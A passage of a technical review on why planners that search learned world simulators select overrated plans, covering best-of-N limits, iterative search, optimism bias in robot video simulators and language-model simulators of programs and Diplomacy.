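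Narrower proposals stay closer to the data but may miss the plan the agent needs. *Back on Track* (2026) describes this trade-off in a system that corrects a robot policy while it runs. The system centres its candidates on the action the policy suggests, which, according to the paper, reduces the exploitation of simulator errors but does not eliminate it.

Long plans give the search more chances to go outside the simulator's training data. If each step has a 2% chance of doing so, a plan of 5 steps has a 10% chance and one of 30 steps a 45% chance. Small errors also build up, because the simulator predicts each step from its own previous prediction. If every step adds an error of 0.01 and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the total after 30 steps is at most 0.3. If each step also enlarges earlier errors by 10%, the total can reach about 1.6. On PushT, Jia and colleagues doubled the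 distance to the goal. In half of the failures at that distance, the planner had tried a candidate that the simulator ranked at least as high as a known solution.

A plan can also be unfamiliar when each of its actions is ordinary. With ten familiar movements, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five and ten billion of ten, so even a large dataset will contain few of the longer ones. Many of the missing sequences cause no trouble because they lead through familiar situations, but some lead through unfamiliar ones. Tian and colleagues studied a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the planned actions were outside the range of the training data, and forcing every action into that range didn't make the search less likely to abandon a working plan for a failing one. For 95% of the failing plans, the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real camera image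 would be. A check of only the predicted outcome can therefore miss that the plan is unusual.

Repeated refinement moves a plan further toward whatever the simulator scores highly. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) examines planners that calculate how a small change to each action would alter the predicted outcome, then make the changes that improve it. Nothing in this procedure keeps the actions close to the expert recordings used in training. In a maze task, the predicted distance to the goal fell steadily while the actual distance did not. The cross-entropy method, which also refines plans repeatedly, showed practically no such gap on the same task, so repeated refinement doesn't always fail.

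Choosing plans outside the data is harmful only if the simulator also extrapolates wrongly. You et al. built artificial control systems to test this. When the system was linear, planners lost nothing by going outside the data. The average loss was 0.61 with moderate nonlinearity and 11.9 with strong nonlinearity. They also claim that a linear simulator can't give its best score to a truly bad plan, but this holds only if the world is linear too. In the worked example, the simulator is linear and its highest-scoring plans are the worst ones.

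### A limit for best-of-N selection

Suppose each proposal has probability p of belonging to some class of plans, such as tosses. Best-of-N selection can choose a toss only if at least one of the N candidates is a toss. The chance of that is at most the sum of the N separate chances, so

P(the winner is a toss) ≤ Np.

This limit holds however badly the simulator overrates tosses, even if the candidates aren't independent. If one proposal in 10,000 is a toss, the best of 16 is a toss at most 0.16% of the time, and the best of 1,000 at most 10% of the time. In the worked example, p is 2.3% for plans beyond x = 2, so the limit for ten candidates is 23%, close to the actual 21%.

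Selecting from N candidates can raise the probability of any plan by at most a factor of N. So if proposals are overrated by c on average, counting underrated ones as zero, the winner is overrated by at most Nc on average. In the worked example, c is 0.034, so the limit is 0.34 for ten candidates and 3.4 for 100. The actual figures are 0.32 and 2.09. Demski and Garrabrant give the same kind of guarantee for a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. Its average overestimate is at most c/f.

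The limit is useful only when unfamiliar plans are rare among the proposals. For the four-legged robot with random joint commands, p is close to 1, so the limit is uninformative.

Iterative search has no such limit, because each round draws from a new distribution. Suppose a plan consists of 30 numbers, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and x is their sum divided by √30. Then x has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as in the worked example. The cross-entropy method draws 300 plans, keeps the 30 with the highest x, and fits a separate normal distribution to each of the 30 numbers. Ignoring sampling noise, the average x of new plans is 1.75 after one round, 3.49 after two and 5.19 after three.

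A draw from the original distribution reaches 5.19 about once in ten million tries. Best-of-N selection with the same number of simulated plans (900) would therefore have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a plan, but the iterative search typically proposes one. The plan's true value is −7.6. Its 30 numbers average only 0.95 standard deviations above normal, so no single action has to look strange.

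The search keeps moving because each plan has 30 numbers, so the spread barely shrinks from round to round. If the plan were a single number, the kept plans would be so similar that the spread would collapse, and the search would stall near x = 3.

Gao and colleagues made a similar comparison for language models. Best-of-N selection stays close to the original model, and the divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Reinforcement learning builds each change to the model on the last, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Couso Coddou and colleagues likewise prove a limit on prediction error that covers only the planner's first candidates. On distant goals in one navigation task, choosing the best of a single round of their learned action codes succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 69% for the cross-entropy method using the same codes.

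More search can help even when there is no limit. Zhang and Li report that a wider search raised success rates in the latent simulators they tested, with the scoring rule unchanged. Jia and colleagues found that in 17 of 20 failures on PushT, the simulator scored a known solution above every candidate they had recorded from the search. Those searches failed because they missed a plan the simulator would have ranked correctly.

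### Would a better prior fix both errors?

One could object that extremal failure is just regressional failure with a bad prior. In both cases the agent takes a prediction at face value instead of estimating the plan's true value from everything it has observed. An ideal Bayesian agent would expect simulators to be unreliable on unfamiliar plans and would lower its estimates of those plans' value, just as it shrinks noisy scores.

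This is correct in principle, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that a Bayesian solution works if the agent's probabilities reflect the possible risks well enough. The worked example shows how much probability the agent must give to the true relationship. Suppose that probability is q, and the agent gives the remaining 1 − q to the simulator's straight line. Beyond x = 2, the agent expects to gain (1 − q) − 3q, or 1 − 4q, from each additional unit of x, so it will stop at 2 only if q is above 25%. If q is 10%, it still chooses the highest x available, and it expects the typical winner of 1,000 candidates to have a value of 2.74, when the true value is −1.72.

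More data of the same kind can't correct q, because both relationships make identical predictions up to x = 2. Ordinary prediction error, by contrast, can be measured. An engineer can estimate sampling noise by repeating rollouts, and patternless fixed error by executing some familiar plans and comparing the results with the predictions. The agent's beliefs about the region beyond the data have to come from another source, such as knowledge that cups tip over. *AISC team report* (2023), from the research programme AI Safety Camp, argues that in optimization generally, the best-looking actions tend to be far from the regions where designers have data, so the agent relies heavily on its prior beliefs about how reliable the measure is.

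A correct prior would need to identify which plans the data don't cover and assign realistic probabilities to their possible outcomes, including disasters. It would also need to stay accurate for the plans that score highest under it. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a prior can be trusted to anticipate problems with proposals that a search has optimized to score well under it.

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski (2019) adds that guarantees for Bayesian methods usually assume that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. That assumption is unrealistic when the world is far more complicated than anything the agent can represent. Demski would prefer calibrated learning, in which experience corrects estimates that are regularly too high. That helps with regressional failure, but it offers little protection at extreme values the agent has rarely encountered.

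In an essay about uncertain goals, Demski warns that a hypothesis with less than half of the probability may have no influence on the choice. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal the essay criticizes, replied in a comment that this changes if the hypothesis involves steep losses. In the worked example, for instance, if true value fell by 30 per unit instead of 3 beyond x = 2, a q of just over 3% would be enough to make the agent stop. A cautious prior can therefore protect the agent without specifying exactly what will go wrong, but it will also make the agent reject unfamiliar plans that would have worked.

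### Can one plan suffer from both?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, an online critique, argues that regressional failure isn't an instance of Goodhart's law, since an imperfect measure with a steady relationship to the goal is no worse at high values than elsewhere. It also points out that the taxonomy's categories are hard to prove mutually exclusive because they are defined in different terms. Manheim and Garrabrant don't claim that they are mutually exclusive. They write that the forms often occur together but are still useful to define separately.

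A simulator's score for a plan can contain both random noise and systematic error. The training data covers plans to varying degrees, and a plan that resembles three recorded examples is neither clearly familiar nor clearly unfamiliar. A long search also doesn't always leave the data. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) says that optimization concentrates on plans for which the simulator's error happens to be favourable, but it doesn't say that every optimized plan is outside the training distribution. It therefore makes more sense to classify the parts of an error than whole plans. In the cup example, the toss's score included 1 point of sampling noise and 80 points of extrapolation error.

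The distinction still matters because fixing one error can make the other worse. Suppose the simulator in the worked example also adds sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each rollout. With 100 candidates and one rollout each, the winner's average true value is 0.94. If the agent averages enough rollouts per candidate to remove the noise, that value falls to 0.42, because the noise had weakened the preference for high x and kept many of the winners below 2.

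## Why video simulators show failing plans as successes

Simulators can underrate unfamiliar plans as well as overrate them, but when video simulators of robots misjudge such plans, they often overrate them, even before a search selects the most overrated ones. This is likely because people who record robot demonstrations mostly keep the successful ones. The simulator therefore learns from many videos in which a gripper closes on a cup and the cup ends up on the tray, but few in which the gripper opens halfway and the cup falls.

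### What the scene predicts without the action

Suppose 95% of the recordings end in success, whatever the starting scene. A simulator that ignores the action and always gives success a 95% chance leaves only 0.29 bits of uncertainty per recording about the outcome, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Learning how actions determine success or failure could therefore improve its predictions by at most 0.29 bits per recording. The maximum would be one bit if half the recordings were failures, and zero if none were.

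Learning how actions move the arm improves a video simulator's predictions more than learning how objects behave, because the arm's position changes in almost every frame. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) gave their simulator commands that moved a gripper along one axis at a time. It generated the right movements, although its training data contained no such sequences. It did worse with objects, which sometimes vanished or turned into other objects. The researchers suspect this is because too few training frames show the robot touching anything.

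The design of the simulator can make this worse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *dWorldEval* that most robot video simulators adapt a general video generator and add the action as a side input, and that patterns learned from ordinary video easily override this input. They compared generated videos with true ones by measuring the error in what changes from frame to frame. For WorldGym, the later name of the simulator from Quevedo's team, the error was 0.347 on action sequences that had succeeded and 0.650 on ones that had failed. In one example, WorldGym showed a missed grasp as a successful pickup. For dWorldEval, which processes actions and images together as a single sequence, the error rose only from 0.315 to 0.352. Both simulators were trained on the same data, about 5,500 expert demonstrations and 1,000 failures, so including some failures was not enough to fix the problem in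 WorldGym.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, describe the problem with a formula. They suggest that a simulator trained mostly on successes behaves as if it combined two factors:

p(v | s, a) ∝ q(v | s) · r(v | s, a)

Here v is a video, s is the starting scene and a is the action sequence. The factor q, the scene prior, is how likely each video is given the scene alone. The factor r adjusts q for how well the video fits the action sequence. This factorization is a hypothesis about what training produces, and no simulator literally multiplies the two numbers.

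Under the formula, the odds that a generated video shows success rather than failure are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the action evidence. Suppose 95% of recordings show success, so the prior odds are 19 to 1 for success, and the planned action favours failure by 5 to 1. The resulting odds are 19 to 5, so the simulator shows success 79% of the time for a plan that never works.

Averaging doesn't reduce this fixed error of 79 points, because about 79 of every hundred rollouts will show success. The action evidence would have to favour failure by 19 to 1 to bring the predicted chance of success down to 50%, and by 361 to 1 to bring it down to 5%.

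Combining a strong prior with weak evidence in this way is correct only if the evidence really is weak. Opening the gripper in mid-air practically guarantees that the cup falls, so an accurate simulator would treat that action as overwhelming evidence of failure. The 95% also describes only the actions that demonstrators chose, and a planner tries many that no demonstrator would.

### Testing plans that should fail

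Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, MiraBench, to measure what they call optimism bias. It is the share of failing plans for which the simulator generates a video of success:

OB = E[Y(v) | the plan fails in reality],

where Y(v) is 1 if the generated video v shows success and 0 otherwise. They start with an action sequence that works and change it in one of six ways:

- Weak grip: the hand commands are half as strong from 40% of the way through.
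- Early release: the hand commands drop to 2% of their strength while the robot is carrying the object.
- Slip: the hand runs a quarter of the sequence ahead of the arm, so it opens too soon.
- Shaking: both arms wobble through three cycles around the time of contact.
- Wrist tilt: both wrists turn by an extra 0.8 radians, about 46 degrees.
- Overshoot: the arm commands are 30% larger on the approach, so the hand passes the object.

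The benchmark assumes that each change makes the plan fail. This assumption is safer for an early release than for a weak grip, which might still hold a light object. Some of the simulators accept text instead of motor commands, so their input describes the failure, for example as a robot trying to lift an apple with 0.1 newton of force.

For each test case, the simulator starts from the same picture and generates one video of the original plan and one of the altered plan. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then compares seven frames from late in the two videos. If it classifies most of them as the same, the test counts as optimism bias. The table gives the main results for all twelve configurations. "Failures preserved" is 100% minus the optimism bias, and "GR1" marks simulators with extra training on demonstrations from a humanoid robot, the GR-1.

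| Simulator | Parameters | Input | Tasks completed with normal actions | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo | 2 billion | Motor commands | 14% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 2 billion | Motor commands | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo | 14 billion | Motor commands | 18% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 | 14 billion | Motor commands | 92% | 12.8% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 2 billion | Motor commands | 68% | 17.5% |
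| Cosmos-GR1 | 14 billion | Motor commands | 54% | 15.4% |
| Cosmos-GR1 | 14 billion | Text | 76% | 30.8% |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | Text | 58% | 87.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | 5 billion | Text | 92% | 56.4% |
| Happy Horse | Undisclosed | Text | 96% | 56.4% |
| WanX | Undisclosed | Text | 70% | 46.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Undisclosed | Text | 100% | 35.9% |

Nine of the twelve simulators preserved fewer than half of the failures. Extra training on successful demonstrations improved the smaller DreamDojo from 14% to 92% at showing normal tasks, while the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger DreamDojo models did no better than the smaller ones. In a separate test of whether simulators follow instructions, Wan 2.2 received text saying that the robot tries to lift a milk carton but fails, but it generated a successful lift.

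These scores don't measure false success directly, because the judge only checks whether the altered video looks like the original. DreamDojo without the extra training rarely completed a task even with normal actions. When its two videos look the same, they probably both show a failure, so its 12.8% at the larger size is a poor measure of optimism. For the same reason, extra training probably increased false successes by more than the drop from 48.7% to 23.1% suggests. The judge agreed with human raters 87.8% of the time overall, but it missed two thirds of the cases in which they found clear optimism in Happy Horse, so that model's score is probably too good. Eleven of the twelve scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases each, too few to make gaps of a few points reliable.

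Human ratings come closer to the definition because the raters also judged whether the altered video still showed the task succeeding. The appendix table summarizing these ratings reports success in 60% of 30 videos from the smaller DreamDojo, 38% of 29 from Happy Horse, and none of 29 from Wan 2.1. The paper's figures for the broader judgement of optimism bias are inconsistent. The appendix table gives 62% for Happy Horse and 3% for Wan 2.1, while the main text's pilot table gives 36% and 50%. The text beside the pilot table uses the 62% figure.

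Yang and colleagues warn against treating Wan 2.1's low rate as evidence of accuracy. In one of their examples, its video of the normal plan already fails, so the video of the altered plan has no success to repeat. Their breakdown by type of change uses few videos per type, but it suggests that simulators ignore some parts of an action more than others. Raters found optimism in 73% of videos with an overshoot or shaking, but only 35% of those with a tilted wrist. The smaller DreamDojo ignored every weak grip and early release but none of the wrist tilts.

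MiraBench generates only one video per plan, so it can't separate sampling noise from fixed error. A simulator that shows each failing plan succeeding in 79% of rollouts would get the same average score as one that always shows success for 79% of failing plans and never for the rest.

### Where the data run thin

Missing failures are one kind of gap in the training data. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that such gaps explain most cases in which a simulator produces a fluent, plausible video that doesn't match reality. Hansen and Wang tested this with MMBench2, a dataset they built from 427 hours of video of 210 simulated control tasks, including robot arms, walking robots and arcade games. They trained a simulator with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept the other ten for later tests.

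Video simulators can hallucinate in at least three ways. In a perceptual hallucination, the simulator misrepresents the scene before it predicts anything. Given a maze it has never seen, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from its training data. In an action-marginalized hallucination, the predicted future hardly depends on the action, so a scene prior can determine the prediction instead. One test for this is to swap actions between examples and check whether the prediction error rises. If it hardly does, the action has little effect on the prediction. In a scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during the rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

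Three warning signals need no labels and no extra training:

- The round-trip residual turns a predicted frame's features into a picture, encodes that picture again, and measures how far the new features are from the originals.
- Flow instability measures how much the prediction is still shifting in the later steps of its refinement from random noise.
- Inter-seed variance measures how far predictions from different random seeds disagree, with the scene and action held fixed.

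Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divide each one by the typical amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 sequences held out from training, each adjusted signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. Each also ranked cases in which the simulator ignored the action above cases without that fault about 87% to 89% of the time, compared with 80% for the amount of motion alone. For scene divergence, the signals added almost nothing, scoring 92% to 94% compared with 93% for motion alone.

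The signals estimate how large an error is, not whether it makes a plan look better or worse. Inter-seed variance can also miss an error that appears in nearly every seed. If the prior odds of success were 999 to 1 instead of 19 to 1, the same 5-to-1 evidence of failure would still leave 99.5% of rollouts wrongly showing success, so the variance would be close to zero. Hansen and Wang measured the correlation on recorded sequences, but such signals can fail on plans that a search has optimized.

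Closing the gaps improved the simulator. Long games had dominated the training data, so the researchers sampled equally across tasks instead of across frames. Predictions then depended more on the action, and rollouts became more accurate. The researchers also used the round-trip residual to choose which new data to collect. The agent simulated many action sequences and carried out the one with the largest predicted hallucination, so that the simulator could learn from the real outcome.

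With 50 such trajectories per task, the simulator adapted to the ten tasks it had never seen. An agent planning with it scored 0.276 before the new data and 0.325 afterwards, while choosing actions at random scored 0.118. When the 50 trajectories came from an expert policy or a human player, the agent scored 0.362. Trajectories of random actions lowered the score from 0.276 to 0.228, even though they made the predicted videos much more accurate. With only three test episodes per task, the smaller differences are uncertain. Hansen and Wang add that the results may not carry over to larger simulators or real robots.

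### Familiar policies underrated, odd ones overrated

Quevedo and colleagues measured errors in both directions. They used a video simulator to estimate how often a robot policy called OpenVLA succeeds, and compared the estimates with its success rate in LIBERO, a hand-written physics simulation used as the reference. The video simulator had been trained partly on OpenVLA's attempts, so its training data included actions like the policy's. The researchers added random noise to the actions to make them less like the training data.

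| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 47% | 16% |
| With noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| With noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| With noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

The simulator underestimated the familiar policy on all four groups of tasks and overestimated all three noisy versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each video showed success. When the researchers tested it on recorded videos, it hardly ever mistook a failure for a success, so most of the overestimation probably came from the generated videos.

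Other judges are less reliable. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tested a judge on real videos of 24 successful and 24 failed robot attempts. The judge classified six of the failures, a quarter of them, as successes and made no other errors.

The success prior doesn't explain the underestimates. One possible cause is drift, the gradual build-up of errors over a long generated video, which can make a real success unrecognizable. Li and colleagues found that a version of dWorldEval without memory of earlier frames drifted badly and missed successes for this reason. Drift would also fit Quevedo's results, where the simulated success rate on long tasks was only a third of the true rate. If so, drift lowers the estimated value of good plans while the scene prior raises that of bad plans, which narrows the gap between them.

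Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the simulator nevertheless preserves the ranking of policies, because it puts the three noisy versions in the right order and does the same for the four groups of tasks under the original policy. They don't compare the original policy with the noisy versions. Averaged over the four groups, the original succeeds 67% of the time, but the simulator predicts 42%, which is below the 50% it predicts for the version with the least noise. The standard error on that 50% is 15 points, so the reversal could be chance. But the original's true success rate is almost 58 points higher than that version's, and the predictions don't show this gap.

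### When optimism changes the choice

The harm from optimism depends on which plans it favours. Suppose only one of ten candidate plans works and the prior odds of success are again 19 to 1. If the simulator's predictions don't depend on the action at all, every plan gets a 95% chance of success. The ranking then reflects only sampling noise, so the agent finds the working plan 10% of the time, the same as if it picked at random.

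Now suppose the action evidence is weak but correct, favouring success by 5 to 1 for the working plan and failure by 5 to 1 for the others. The simulator then predicts a 99% success rate for the working plan and 79% for each of the others. An agent that simulates each plan once and picks at random among those that appear to succeed finds the working plan only 12.5% of the time. If it averages a hundred rollouts of each plan, it almost always finds the working one, because that plan has the highest predicted success rate, even though the simulator still overrates the failing plans by 79 percentage points.

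*Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) measured general optimism in two video simulators. Three robot policies looked more successful in both simulators than they were on the real robot. The simulator that had received further training to keep long rollouts stable still tracked the differences between the policies better than the other did. Like a shared offset, such optimism distorts forecasts of a policy's success more than comparisons between policies.

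Selection becomes harmful when simulator error is large enough to rank bad plans above good ones. Suppose Quevedo's averages held for individual plans, and an agent had to choose among ten. Nine are familiar plans, each with a true success rate of 67% and a predicted rate of 42%. The tenth is an odd plan with a true rate of 9% and a predicted rate of 50%. A random pick would succeed 61% of the time. An agent that averaged enough rollouts would always choose the odd plan and succeed 9% of the time. Averaging makes the choice worse here, as it did in the earlier example of fast pushes.

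A simulator can show failing plans as successes even when its predicted success rates correlate well with real ones. *WorldGym*, the later version of Quevedo's study, reports a high correlation for policies trained to control real robots, and dWorldEval's predictions correlated at about 0.9 with real success rates. Most such policies behave sensibly enough to stay near the training data. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cautions that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A planner that searches thousands of action sequences for the highest predicted value is likely to do both.

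## How language-model simulators overrate the plans they select

Language-model simulators, which predict outcomes as text, also overrate plans. In an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, plans succeeded 83% of the time in a language model's simulation but 41% under the game's actual rules. Much of the error came from the simulator having to guess the moves of six opponents.

### From predicted text to a score

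Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, built a web agent from three parts. A language model proposes several actions, such as clicks. A small simulator receives a list of the page's elements and predicts which ones each action would change. A scoring model then rates each predicted outcome against the task's goal, and the agent takes the highest-rated action.

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole programs written for machine-learning competitions, because running each one means training a model. The simulator receives the program, the installed software packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It predicts the type of error (if any), the terminal output, the program's score on validation data, and whether the program would produce a submission file. Best-of-N selection uses the predicted validation score.

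For games, *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses Diplomacy, in which players move armies and fleets across a map of Europe to capture supply centres. The simulator receives the board as text and a player's orders, then writes the next board. A formula counts the centres the player would hold and adds 0.1 for each surviving unit.

The possible errors depend on how outcomes are scored. The Diplomacy agent uses a formula, which rules out misreading the board. The web agent uses a scoring model, which can give the wrong score to a page that the simulator predicted correctly. The program simulator generates the score itself, so a single wrong number can determine which plan the agent selects.

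### What makes a text plan unusual

A text plan can be unusual even if every line is ordinary. Ko and colleagues compared their simulator with a method that finds the most similar training program for the same task and copies its recorded output. The copied output matched the real output of new programs 28% of the time, compared with 78% for the simulator's output. Copying did poorly because changing one line of a program can cause a different error. Similar wording is therefore weak evidence that the training data cover a plan.

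Some outcomes also depend on things the text doesn't show directly. The simulator identified every syntax error in the test programs, since these are visible in the code. But it matched the real output for only 46% of the programs that ran out of time or were interrupted, because predicting a timeout requires estimating how long training will take.

Unfamiliar tasks cause a larger drop. On three competitions that Ko's team left out of training, the simulator's accuracy was 53% instead of 78%. Two larger language models without this training did about as well on the new competitions as on the old ones, so the new competitions probably weren't harder in themselves.

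An action that can't work often changes nothing, but simulators sometimes predict a change anyway. Wu and colleagues tested such cases in text games. When the true state didn't change, GPT-4 predicted the result exactly 74% of the time. Their own small simulator did so 39% of the time after learning from example answers, and 84% after further training that rewarded correct predictions.

Robot recordings mostly show successes, but 59% of the half a million programs in Ko's training data crashed or ran out of time. The researchers kept these failures on purpose, arguing that a simulator trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where accuracy matters most for a search. The success prior in video simulators makes this plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training a simulator on clean runs alone.

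### Why a fluent account of success is weak evidence

A language model can describe a success as smoothly as a failure, so a fluent description is weak evidence that a plan will work. Li and colleagues note in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* that free-form descriptions are easy for language models to produce but do little to ensure that the predicted state is consistent or complete. For example, a simulator can predict a web page that confirms an order even though the shopping basket was empty.

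The usefulness of a simulator's predictions depends on how much more often it predicts success for plans that work than for plans that fail. Suppose a quarter of all candidate programs work, and the simulator predicts success for 90% of the working ones and 60% of the failing ones. Of every 200 programs, it predicts success for 45 that work and 90 that fail, so a prediction of success raises the chance that a program works only from 25% to 33%. Realistic timings and file names in the predicted output don't change this if they also appear for failing programs.

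Searching longer doesn't help either. An agent that keeps drawing programs until the simulator predicts success still ends up with a failing program two-thirds of the time.

### When one model proposes, simulates and judges

Wu and colleagues used the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, to propose web actions and to score their predicted outcomes. A separate model simulated those outcomes. They didn't test whether using one model for both proposing and scoring causes errors, so the argument that follows is an inference.

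Suppose a model learned from outdated documentation that describes an option since removed from a software package. It may write a program that uses the option, predict that the program runs, and then rate the predicted output highly. If separate models simulated and judged the program, and each independently missed the mistake 20% of the time, both would miss it 4% of the time. If one model writes, simulates, and judges the program, it may miss the mistake nearly every time. Repeating the simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would make the same error again. Using different models helps less than the 4% figure suggests if they learned from the same outdated documentation.

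A simulator helps more when it has information that the proposer lacks. Ko's simulator receives the versions of the installed packages and has learned from real runs. In one test, a language model combined four candidate programs into a new one. The new program produced a valid submission 37% of the time when the model received only the code, and 49% when it also received the simulator's predicted outputs. Giving the model the real outputs instead did no better, at 47%. The benefit would probably have been smaller if the language model had predicted the outputs itself.

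### Predicting a game without the opponents' moves

In Diplomacy, seven players write their orders in secret, and the game carries them all out at once. Ni and colleagues started from 33,279 recorded games between people who could not exchange messages. They kept the 99.7% that a rules engine reproduced exactly, so the engine could serve as the reference environment. Their seven-player games contain 940,000 steps from one board to the next.

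They also used 79 million orders from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events. The simulator predicts whether a price there will fall, stay the same or rise over the next hour. No engine can show what would have happened after a different order, so the researchers could check predictions only against recorded prices.

They tested each simulator in two conditions. In one, it received everyone's orders. In the other, it received only the agent's own orders, as it would in real use, and had to allow for what the others might do. If h is the history, a the agent's action, b the actions of everyone else and o the outcome, the correct prediction is

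P(o | h, a) = Σ_b P(b | h, a) · P(o | h, a, b).

The first factor is how likely the others are to act in a given way, and the second is how the world responds to all the actions together. The first factor is unnecessary when everyone's orders are known.

The researchers prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6-Sol, and trained two smaller Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples from each dataset. In Diplomacy, a prediction counts as correct only if the whole board is right.

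| Simulator | Diplomacy, all orders known | Diplomacy, own orders only | Polymarket, all orders known | Polymarket, own orders only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1% | 6.7% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5% | 7.5% | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 59.7% | 20.1% | 66.1% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 65.1% | 20.8% | 65.5% | 60.2% |

Accuracy is lowest in movement phases, when armies fight. The larger Qwen3 model predicted 30.8% of those boards correctly when given all orders and 1.8% when given only its own. Predicting that every opposing unit would stay in place did just as well, at 1.9%. These figures count a board as wrong if even one unit is wrong, but the model was also close to a simple baseline when units were scored separately. It scored 84.3 out of 100 across all phases, while copying the current board unchanged scored 81.5.

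More training data helped the models learn the rules but not predict what opponents would do. With 320,000 examples, the smaller Qwen3 model got 88.4% of boards right when it had all players' orders. With only its own orders, it still got 1.9% of movement phases right. Longer histories didn't help in those phases. In games where players could negotiate, adding their messages didn't improve a trained model's accuracy either.

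Hiding other traders' orders reduced accuracy less on Polymarket, because a large order can move the price by itself. Giving the smaller Qwen3 model the other traders' orders raised its accuracy by only about one point when the agent had placed a large order, compared with about 22 points when the agent did nothing.

### False effects of orders nobody gave

Choosing between plans requires predicting the results of actions that nobody took. Ni and colleagues replaced a player's recorded orders with alternatives, such as random legal orders or an order for every unit to stay put. The game engine computed the true result with the other players' orders unchanged.

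Some of these alternatives led to exactly the same board as the original orders. In those cases, the larger Qwen3 model still predicted a different board 59.6% of the time, or 29.4% when it was given the other players' orders. Players write their orders in secret, so changing one player's orders can't affect what the others do in that round. But a simulator that has to fill in the missing orders may fill them in differently for each plan, testing one plan against passive opponents and another against aggressive ones.

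The GPT-6 models got worse with the extra information. GPT-6-Sol's rate of false changes rose from 40.4% to 83.3%, and GPT-6-Luna's from 45.9% to 89.7%. Sampling noise is part of the reason. The researchers repeated 17 prompts at the setting that should minimize randomness, and GPT-6-Sol predicted the same changes every time for only three. The Qwen3 models did so for all 17, so their false changes are systematic errors that a rerun wouldn't expose.

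A simulator that predicts recorded outcomes well can still respond poorly to changed actions. On Polymarket, Ni's team reversed the agent's orders and compared the predicted price response with the average response in past trades. GPT-6-Luna matched the direction of that average 93.6% of the time, while both Qwen3 models matched it about 52% of the time, close to chance, even though they were much better at predicting recorded prices. Averages from past trades don't establish what the reversed orders would have caused.

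### Plans that succeed only in the simulator

Ni and colleagues tested complete plans with DipNet, a program trained to imitate human Diplomacy players. DipNet chose the agent's orders for ten phases inside each simulator, starting from 500 different boards. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the engine against opponents that DipNet also controlled. A plan succeeded if the agent finished with at least as many supply centres as it started with.

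| Simulator | Own orders only: success in simulator | Own orders only: same plans in engine | All orders known: success in simulator | All orders known: same plans in engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |

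For the smaller Qwen3 model with only the agent's orders, 82.8% of plans succeeded in the simulator but only 41.2% succeeded in the engine, so at least half of the simulated successes must have failed in the engine.

The gap has two parts. DipNet succeeded 65% of the time when it played directly in the engine and could respond to each new board, so the simulator had overrated the same player by about 18 points. The replayed orders lost the other 24 points because they were a fixed script written for boards the simulator had predicted wrongly. The model scored 55 out of 100 on individual units after five phases of building on its own predictions, compared with 86 when it received the true board before each phase.

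DipNet followed its usual policy and didn't compare plans in the simulator, so selection did not contribute to the optimism in this result.

The simulator may overrate plans because it writes out only a single future, though Ni's team didn't test this explanation. Suppose three neighbours each have a 30% chance of attacking. The most likely outcome is no attack, so a simulator that writes only the most likely board will never show one. Yet the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. A simulator that sampled the neighbours' orders realistically would show an attack in about two thirds of its rollouts, and averaging those rollouts would give the plan a fair score.

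### More candidates, but no more real gain

In another experiment, the agent did choose among plans. In each movement phase, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders, the simulator predicted the board after each, and the agent used the set with the best score.

When the simulator received the opponents' actual orders, the agent gained more supply centres as the number of candidates grew. With ten candidates, the agent chose nearly as well using the smaller Qwen3 model trained on 320,000 examples as it did using the engine itself. When the same model received only the agent's orders, the agent gained almost nothing by choosing among candidates. When Ni and colleagues then raised the number of candidates to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept growing, but the real gain did not.

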